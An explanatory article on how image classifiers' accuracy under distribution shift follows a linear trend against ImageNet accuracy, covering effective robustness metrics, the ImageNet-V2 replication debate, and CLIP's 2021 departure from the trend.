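# Linear robustness trends in ImageNet classifiers and how web-pretrained models such as CLIP departed from them

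## How robustness to distribution shift is measured

Robustness to distribution shift is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy on data that differ from its training data. Much of the careful measurement comes from image classification, where researchers share the ImageNet benchmark and have built further test sets around it. For models trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on those further sets follows accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set along a nearly straight line. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web and released in 2021, landed well above that line. How far above depends on a few seemingly minor definitions.

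### ImageNet and the supervised recipe

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. By August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts. Research on classification mostly uses a subset selected by the organisers of an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. No class contains another, but some are very similar; for example, 120 are breeds of dog.

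The organisers collected images for each class by entering its synonyms into several image search engines, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the object, with several workers voting on each image. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

Through the 2010s, classifiers were usually built by supervised learning on ImageNet. The last layer of a neural network produces one score per class, and training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights on the labelled images so that the correct class scores higher. The trained network can only answer with one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most papers use the validation images as the test set. AlexNet, which made this approach famous in 2012, gives the correct class its highest score on 56.5% of these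 images. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used as a reference point, does so on about 76%, and PNASNet, the best ImageNet model evaluated in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), does so on 82.9%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that a small test error certifies future performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training set. The distribution is the process that produced the images and labels, including the websites, the years, the search terms and the instructions to annotators. A change in any of these is a distribution shift. Accuracy on a test set drawn like the training data is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on a set collected or altered differently is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

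### The shifted test sets

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which use unmodified images collected in a different way, from synthetic shifts, which alter existing images by computer to test robustness. Five of the six test sets that recur in the literature on ImageNet models are natural shifts.

ImageNet-V2 was meant to be the mildest shift. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 new images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, restricted them to a similar range of upload dates, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models.

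ObjectNet differs more from typical photographs because Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints when collecting it (*ObjectNet*, 2019), so that a model could not rely on, for example, an object usually appearing upright in a kitchen. The set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and they reported performance 40–45% below that on other benchmarks. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that many of the scenes contain several objects, so a classifier that names one other than the labelled object is failing at a different task. Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after Borji corrects for this.

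ImageNet-R (short for "renditions") contains 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and origami figures. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They note that ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so the set tests classifiers on material that ImageNet's makers deliberately excluded. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as more than 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

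ImageNet-A is natural in the sense that its images are unedited, but it includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They came from a large pool of labelled images downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. The set again covers 200 classes.

ImageNet-C is a synthetic benchmark that applies 19 kinds of corruption to ordinary ImageNet images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) groups these corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and researchers commonly report an average over all corruptions and levels.

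Accuracy on two test sets should be compared over the same classes. A standard ResNet-50 is right 36.1% of the time on ImageNet-R, which covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with 92.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The same kind of network scores only 76% on ImageNet as a whole, because the 200 classes are easier to choose among than the full 1,000. Taori and colleagues match classes in the same way for every shifted test set that lacks some of ImageNet's classes.

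They also restrict their natural shifts to test sets whose labels people have reviewed, because otherwise a fall in accuracy might only mean that the new labels are worse. With reviewed labels, an ideal classifier should show no substantial fall, and people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Chance also affects measured accuracy, but with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for one model's accuracy extends at most about one percentage point in either direction. The falls on ImageNet-V2 are therefore far too large to be sampling noise, though a difference of half a point between two models may well be.

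### Why OOD accuracy alone misleads

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy alone is a poor way to rank models by robustness, because it also depends on how accurate they are in general. Taori and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with five for the first. Its lead on the shifted test owes more to its being a better classifier in general than to any particular resistance to the shift.

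Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose is no better, because a model that guesses at random loses none under any shift. In the ImageNet-R experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, the network with the smallest gap between ordinary images and renditions, 43.5 points, had been trained adversarially, on images with tiny perturbations designed to cause mistakes. The plain ResNet-50 had a gap of 56 points. But the adversarially trained network was also the least accurate of all the tested models on renditions, at 31.4%. Its gap was small mostly because adversarial training had made it much less accurate on ordinary images.

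A fair comparison of models' accuracy on the shifted test has to account for their accuracy on the standard test. This requires a curve that predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy from in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

### Logit, probit and the baseline

The curve is a straight line once the axes have been stretched. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so a sloping line through raw accuracies can describe the data only over part of that range; extended far enough, it predicts scores below zero or above 100%. Two standard transformations remove the limits. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

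logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

An accuracy of 50% has odds of one to one and a logit of 0. An accuracy of 90% has odds of nine to one and a logit of about 2.2, and 99% gives about 4.6. The probit does the same job with the normal distribution:

probit(x) = Φ⁻¹(x)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so the probit of 90% is the point with 90% of the bell curve's area to its left, about 1.28. The logit and probit both range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and both stretch the last few percentage points before 100% much more than the same number of points around 50%. Between 10% and 90%, the logit is 1.6 to 1.7 times the probit, so the choice between them makes little difference there. Taori and colleagues use the logit, while Miller and colleagues use the probit and report that the trends are substantially more precise on either scale than on raw accuracies.

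To build the baseline, one takes a set of ordinary models, measures each on both tests, transforms the accuracies and fits a line by linear regression. Taori and colleagues fit theirs on "standard" models only, meaning networks trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no special measure for robustness; they had 78 of these. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting function out as

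β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

where x is the ID accuracy, w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and expit is the inverse of the logit, which turns the result back into an accuracy. β(x) is thus the OOD accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with ID accuracy x.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting that expectation. If acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one, then Taori and colleagues define

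ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

The line is fitted on the transformed scale, but ρ is a difference between untransformed accuracies, so it is in percentage points. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fitted line is logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from a logit multiplies the odds by about 0.55. A model with 76% ID accuracy has odds of 3.17 to one, so the line predicts odds of 1.74 to one on the shifted test, or about 63.5% accuracy. If the model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness ρ is 6.5 points. Its accuracy is still six points lower than on the ID test, so ρ can be clearly positive even when a good part of the predicted 12.5-point drop remains.

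The same invented line predicts quite different falls at different levels of accuracy:

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.4% | 14.6 points |
| 76% | 63.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 points |
| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 points |

Relative to this line, the hypothetical model that went from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of about +6.3 points, and the one that went from 90% to 76% has about −7.2 points. The first model therefore ranks higher on effective robustness, even though its OOD accuracy is slightly lower.

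Effective robustness has a blind spot of its own. A technique can lift a model above the line by damaging it, so long as ID accuracy suffers enough. Staying with the invented line, take an ordinary model at 76% and 63.5%, and suppose some intervention drags it down to 60% on the standard test and 52% on the shifted one. The line predicts 45.2% for a model at 60%, so ρ has risen from zero to 6.8 points. Anyone who has to use the model on shifted data is nevertheless worse off by 11.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares the altered model f′ with the model f from which it came:

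τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the example, τ is −11.5 points. Real cases are similar. On one video test that scores each clip by its worst frame in a run of nearly identical frames, adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

A positive τ is not enough on its own either. Under the invented line, replacing a network at 76% ID accuracy with one at 80% raises OOD accuracy by about five points but leaves ρ at zero. The gain is useful, but it is exactly what the higher ID accuracy predicts. A robustness intervention should therefore improve both measures, because a positive τ shows that OOD accuracy rose and a positive ρ shows that it is higher than ID accuracy alone would predict.

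Values of ρ from different papers are not always comparable, because papers calculate it differently. It can be computed for each shifted set separately or, as in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), from accuracy averaged over several sets. The pool of baseline models also varies. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses only models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, and checks for each shift that they form a strong linear trend before using it as the baseline. A single line does not fit ImageNet-A. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5% with 200 classes, while above ResNet-50's level each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This bend results from how the dataset's creators chose the images. Taori and colleagues fit two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, and Shi and colleagues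 leave the set out. High baseline accuracy also limits ρ, since no model can have an effective robustness above five points where the baseline already predicts 95%.

### Three ways of using a pretrained model

It is obvious what to plot on the two axes for a network trained on ImageNet from scratch. The choice is less clear for a model pretrained on another, usually much larger, dataset, because there is more than one way to turn it into an ImageNet classifier.

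Zero-shot classification uses no ImageNet training images. Class names replace the labelled examples used in supervised training, which requires a model that has learned to match pictures with text. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model converts all 1,000 captions and the test image into lists of numbers. The predicted class is the one whose caption has the numbers closest to the image's.

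A linear probe uses labelled examples but leaves the pretrained network unchanged. Each training image passes through the network once, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. A simple classifier then computes a weighted sum of these features for each class, and only its weights are learned from ImageNet.

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on ImageNet's labelled images, usually adjusting every layer of the network. This was already common before CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, tested a model whose makers had pretrained it on about a billion Instagram images with their hashtags and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

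One pretrained network can therefore appear at three different points on the same plot, with three different values of ρ. The zero-shot version was not trained on ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet accuracy is "in-distribution" (ID) for it only by convention. Shi and colleagues observe that earlier work on CLIP still used ImageNet as the only ID test set, and they think this may have exaggerated the values of ρ.

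## The linear trend among ImageNet classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Researchers found the linear trend while testing for adaptive overfitting. By 2018, they had been comparing image classifiers on the same few test sets for years, and many had tuned their models by watching the test score. Adaptive overfitting occurs when a model chosen this way scores higher partly because of quirks in those particular images. The obvious way to check for it is to collect new images by the original procedure and test the existing models on them.

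### Two benchmarks rebuilt

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, ran this check on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 thumbnail pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers had taken the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images filed under about 75,000 keywords, and had left some unused under every keyword they drew on. The team could therefore look up the keyword of each CIFAR-10 picture and draw new pictures in nearly the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One author chose candidates by following the original instructions to annotators, another threw out the doubtful ones, and they removed near-copies of existing pictures. They ran no classifier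 on the new set of about 2,000 images until it was finished.

All 30 classifiers did worse on the new test set. The widely used ResNet and VGG networks fell from about 93% to 85% accuracy, and the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Some older methods lost as much as 15 points. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line with a slope of 1.62 predicted accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the original.

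The team then tested several possible causes of the drop. Sampling error was only about 1.2 points. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images were near-copies of training images, which classifiers almost always got right, but this could account for at most one point. Retuning the settings of a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.25% to 85.84%. Adding half of the new images to the training data barely improved accuracy, which Recht and colleagues took as evidence against a large distribution shift. This last test was weak because it added only about 1,000 images to 50,000.

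ImageNet-V2, the reproduction that Recht and colleagues published in 2019, showed the same pattern on a much larger benchmark. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the more lenient "top-5" score, which accepts an answer if the true class is among a model's five best guesses, the best model lost six points, or roughly five years of progress at the pace of the annual competition. The fitted line was

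new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. A larger collection of models on the new CIFAR-10 images gave a slope of 1.69.

### The case against overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of adaptive overfitting, the middle one is the effect of distribution shift, and the last is ordinary sampling error, which is too small to matter here.

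Comparing many models can help separate overfitting from distribution shift, which one model's scores cannot do. Later models came from more rounds of tuning against the old test set, yet they lost less accuracy on new images than earlier models did. In the 2018 study, the best CIFAR-10 network led a standard ResNet by four points on the old test set and by eight on the new one. If tuning had inflated the later models' scores, they should have lost the most, and the fitted line should have flattened towards the top.

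This argument does not rule out every kind of overfitting. If years of tuning had raised every model's accuracy on the old images by about the same amount, the whole line would be lower but no flatter, and the data would look much as they do. Recht and colleagues concede this, and say that testing for it would probably require new images drawn from exactly the original distribution, which nobody had.

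The team did have direct evidence that small changes in how images are collected can produce drops of this size. From a single pool of Flickr candidates, they assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test set, each with ten images per class. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who agree that a picture shows its class.

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
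|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies first | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked by hand that the labels were right in all three versions. Accuracy still differs by 14 points between the hardest and easiest versions, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy. A straight line fits the results well on each version. Changing how strictly candidate images were filtered therefore moves the line up or down, but the trend stays linear.

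A small mathematical model shows how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on every test set, so the probits on any two sets are linear functions of each other. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and the intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). Harder images in the new set lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens it. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Theoretical work began looking for that explanation in 2021. The model makes one strong assumption, that all classifiers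 agree on which images are hard.

### How much of the drop was an artefact

The new images in the first row of the table had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images, so people had found the new images very slightly easier to recognise. Classifiers were still almost 12 points less accurate on them.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of this to noise in the selection frequencies, each of which was estimated from roughly ten workers. The paper compares the matching procedure to sorting coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and pick out the fair coins that landed heads every time, their recorded flips match those of the rigged coins, but another ten flips would reveal the difference.

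ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, whereas the pool of Flickr candidates contained many doubtful ones. A candidate that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely to be a worse image whose score was too high by chance, while an ImageNet image with the same score was more likely to be a better one whose score was too low. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues show that the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool, with a weight of n / (n + α + β) on the intended distribution. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. With the values they use for illustration (α = β = 2) and ten workers per image, the pool has a weight of 29%.

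They then showed both sets of images to new workers, 40 per image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7%, so the new set, which had led by two points, trailed by 4.5. Both figures were higher than before, probably because these workers were better paid and screened for reliability. To check that this change in procedure did not explain the result, they also reanalyzed the original annotations. Matching on five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were the cause.

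After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remain unexplained. This estimate comes from a fitted model of the true frequencies. Reweighting the images by the new frequencies leaves 5.7 points unexplained, and a standard statistical correction for small samples leaves 4.6. The remainder could be overfitting, a real difference between the distributions, or further noise from workers who differ in how readily they accept a picture.

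The correction also weakens the case against overfitting, because it lowers the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. It is no longer clear that a gain on the old test set brought a larger gain on the new one. The original slope was weak evidence anyway, because a constant shift on the probit scale also produces a slope above one in raw accuracies over 50%. On the probit scale, the published scores of AlexNet and PNASNet give a slope of about 0.94. Neither slope suggests that progress on the old test set failed to carry over to the new one, which would require a slope near zero among the later models.

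The corrected accuracies still fall on a straight line. This matters far more for measuring effective robustness than the size of the drop does, because effective robustness (ρ) is a model's distance from a line fitted on the same images. A bias that makes those images harder for every model therefore lowers the line along with the models' accuracies.

### 204 models in 213 conditions

Researchers next asked whether any technique could make a model more robust than the linear trend predicted from its ordinary accuracy. Inventors of many techniques had claimed to improve robustness, but they had mostly tested on synthetic shifts and had seldom corrected for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions in total. They describe 78 of the models as standard, 86 as having some robustness intervention, and 30 as trained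 on substantially more data than the usual ImageNet set, although these counts add up to only 194. The interventions included adversarial training, ways of altering the training images, and changes to the network that make it less sensitive to small displacements. Most of the 213 conditions were image corruptions at several levels of severity.

As architectures improved over nearly a decade, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, the standard models moved up the line but stayed close to it. On ImageNet-V2 the fit had an r² of 1.00 to two decimals, so ordinary ImageNet accuracy accounted for practically all of the variation in shifted accuracy. On ObjectNet r² was 0.95. On single frames from two sets of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, it was 0.95 and 0.83. The team suggests that the fit on YTBB-Robust is looser because its categories do not match ImageNet's well, and perhaps because the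 video sets are small.

Most interventions did no better. A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for a plain ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.08 points. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. On ObjectNet, robustness to corruptions was uncorrelated with effective robustness (−0.01).

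Corruption robustness did correlate moderately with effective robustness on the video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, and some individual corruptions predicted natural shifts better than the average did. Brightness was the best predictor for ImageNet-V2, with a correlation of 0.56. But when Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images of altered brightness, its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.28 points, so they did not get a method for making models robust from the correlation.

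Some techniques that used no extra data did help on the renditions in ImageNet-R. A larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained network with built-in noise removal reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate on renditions than the model it came from. However, the evidence indicates that no such technique helped consistently across natural shifts, and the effects on ImageNet-V2 were tiny.

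Adversarially trained networks also showed effective robustness on video, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust when scored on the worst of up to 20 neighbouring frames. This is plausible because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Even so, the ResNet-50 variants had negative relative robustness on average, strongly negative on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but only 0.7 points below zero on YTBB-Robust.

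Interventions also made little difference on ImageNet-A, where the trend is a bent curve. Taori and colleagues interpret the steep improvement above ResNet-50's level as a sign that filtering against one model selects images that are hard mainly for models of that generation. They cite a similar case in language processing. When researchers released Swag, a test of commonsense inference filtered the same way, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

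### More data, the recorded exception

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and its effect was inconsistent. The following models show how much the effect varied on ImageNet-V2.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 points |
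| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | JFT-300M, 300 million images held by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.23 points |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | Full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.35 points |

The Noisy Student model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicted a fall of 8.6. Standard networks scatter by up to about a point on either side of the line, so this 1.1-point difference is barely distinguishable from ordinary variation. The result for Instagram pretraining looks more reliable, because four ResNeXt networks of different sizes all landed between 1.3 and 1.6 points above the line.

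The amount of data does not explain the differences. The model with the largest gain in the table was trained on part of ImageNet's 14 million images, many times fewer than the Instagram collection contains. The two JFT-300M models used the same images but fell on opposite sides of the line. They differ in architecture and training method, since Noisy Student uses self-training, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier model assigned. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may play a part, but they could not isolate its effect.

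The gains were larger on other shifts. The Noisy Student model had 7.4 points of effective robustness on the neighbouring-frame test of YTBB-Robust, and the best model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the Instagram and JFT-300M datasets may themselves contain renditions, in which case ImageNet-R partly tested the models on a kind of image they had already seen. They asked the makers of the Instagram dataset how common renditions were in it, but had not received an answer by the time of writing.

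### What the forecast rested on

Taori and colleagues argued that larger datasets brought diminishing returns, and that even 1,000 times more data left most of the accuracy gap open. They therefore expected that robustness to natural shifts would "likely require new algorithmic ideas". They also called for a better understanding of how training data affect robustness, a recommendation that is easy to overlook given CLIP's results the following year.

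Two experiments tested whether the number of training images or classes affected effective robustness. One trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, or about 40,000 images. The other trained networks on only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested them all on the same 125. Networks trained on less data were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but they stayed on the linear trend. Neither more images nor more classes had any visible effect on effective robustness.

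This is good evidence about the effect of dataset size, but very little evidence about other properties of the data. A random half of ImageNet comes from the same websites and search terms as the whole, and the same kind of annotators approved it. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that random subsets may be a poor model of real dataset growth. They add that extra data might begin to help only once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly saturated, a point none of their subsets could reach because all were smaller than ImageNet.

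The 30 models with extra data used images from different sources, but they also differed in almost everything else, including architecture, labels and training method, so no comparison among them isolated the effect of the image source. The "diminishing returns" were an impression from a few scattered models, several of which gained nothing, rather than a measured curve. It was reasonable to expect diminishing returns from another tenfold increase in the same kinds of data. The experiments gave much less reason to expect them with images from a different source, or with a model that learned from something other than class labels.

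## CLIP's departure from the trend, 2021

Unlike the ImageNet classifiers, CLIP was trained on images from the web and learned from the text that accompanied them instead of class labels. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. In 2016, Ang Li and colleagues at Facebook's research lab had tried a similar idea with the titles, descriptions and tags of 30 million Flickr photos and reached 11.5%.

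### Training on captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) was trained on 400 million pairs, each an image and a piece of text found with it. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image and a text into vectors with the same number of entries. Both vectors are scaled to length one, so multiplying them entry by entry and summing the products gives their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

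Each training step starts with a random batch of N pairs. The encoders process all N images and all N texts, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, N² numbers in all. Only N of these belong to true pairs. The task is to pick out the right text for each image and the right image for each text. If xᵢ is the encoded image of pair i and yᵢ its encoded text, the two losses are

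image-to-text loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / σ) ]

text-to-image loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / σ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ / σ) ]

and the contrastive loss is their average. The fraction in the first formula is the probability that the model gives to the correct text out of the N in the batch. σ is the "temperature", a number learned during training that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

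Take an invented batch of three pairs, with σ fixed at 0.1 and the following similarities:

| | "goldfish in a bowl" | "ripe banana" | "my yellow teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the goldfish | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the banana | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Photo of the teapot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Dividing by σ turns the first row into 3, 1 and 1, so the goldfish photo is matched to its own caption with probability e³ / (e³ + e + e), or 79%. The probability is 67% for the banana photo and 58% for the teapot photo, and the image-to-text loss is 0.40. When captions are matched to photos, the teapot caption is as similar to the banana photo as to the teapot photo, so the correct photo gets a probability of only 42%, which raises the text-to-image loss to 0.45. The contrastive loss is 0.42, compared with 1.10 (ln 3) for uniform guessing. The next weight update will mostly move the teapot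 caption closer to the teapot photo and away from the banana photo.

OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*, gives the actual number of candidate texts as 32,768. A batch of that size has more than a billion image-text similarities, and many of the wrong captions will be nearly right, so the encoders have to make finer distinctions. In *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of batch size on a small model of the same type. Raising the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768, while keeping the total number of training examples the same, increased zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 55.6% to 59.3%.

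OpenAI's team first tried to train a network to produce the text that went with each image, but found this hard to scale. In small and medium-sized experiments, matching images with their text was four to ten times more efficient at reaching a given zero-shot accuracy. Replacing the ResNet image encoder with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, made training about three times more efficient still. The best model trained for two weeks on 256 graphics processors.

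### From captions to an ImageNet classifier

CLIP's standard method for zero-shot classification uses several text prompts per class. It inserts each class name into a set of templates, encodes the resulting prompts, and averages the encodings into one vector per class, which it compares with the encoded test image.

CLIP calculates a score for each class in almost the same way as the last layer of a supervised network, as a weighted sum of image features. But CLIP's text encoder produces the weights from the class name, whereas a supervised network learns them from labelled photographs.

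A zero-shot classifier's training data may already include the concepts it recognises. Pham and colleagues give the example of a photo uploaded as "my_golden_retriever.jpg". If the file name becomes the training text, the model has effectively been trained on a labelled golden retriever. They therefore prefer the term "zero-shot transfer".

### The test on seven natural shifts

The CLIP paper evaluated zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts from Taori and colleagues: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the two video sets. Every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the trend line for the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues had collected. Averaged over the seven sets, with ImageNet accuracy measured on matching classes, the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy was up to 75% smaller than for ImageNet models.

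OpenAI also compared the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 points |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 points |

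Because the two models are matched on ImageNet accuracy, any baseline trend line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, and the last column is exactly the difference in their effective robustness. ResNet-101 is an ordinary ImageNet model and should be close to the line, so the column is a fair estimate of how far CLIP is above it.

CLIP's 74-point lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is inflated because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network, trained on the same photographs, and repeats many of its mistakes. The images were not selected for CLIP's mistakes. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average lead on the other four sets is still 33 points.

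CLIP's smallest gain is on ImageNet-V2. It is 5.8 points, far less than the gains on sketches and renditions, partly because ResNet-101 loses only 11.9 points on ImageNet-V2 to begin with. CLIP loses 6.1, about half as much. On ImageNet-Sketch, which also covers all 1,000 classes and so allows the same comparison, the drop shrinks from 51 points to 16, or by 69%. CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift, is therefore also smaller as a proportion of the drop. It is still large by earlier standards, since the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of only 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2.

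CLIP's gain of almost 40 points on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs, shows that its advantage extends beyond drawings and paintings.

CLIP scores higher on the renditions in ImageNet-R than on ImageNet only because ImageNet-R has fewer classes. This does not affect the comparison between the two models, since both are scored on the same classes in every row.

A later evaluation, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), confirmed that every CLIP model it tested had higher effective robustness on natural shifts than standard ImageNet models. The CLIP models also had positive relative robustness over the corresponding standard models on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2. Most CLIP models are less accurate on ImageNet than a good supervised network, and a few points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 may not make up the difference, so there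 was little reason to prefer CLIP for photographs much like ImageNet's.

### The authors' explanation

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" proposed that a zero-shot model cannot exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, because it never trained on ImageNet. Supervised training reinforces any pattern that helps a network name the class, including patterns in how ImageNet's photographs were chosen. These patterns raise the network's ImageNet score but do not hold in a test set collected in another way. OpenAI compared such a network to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers.

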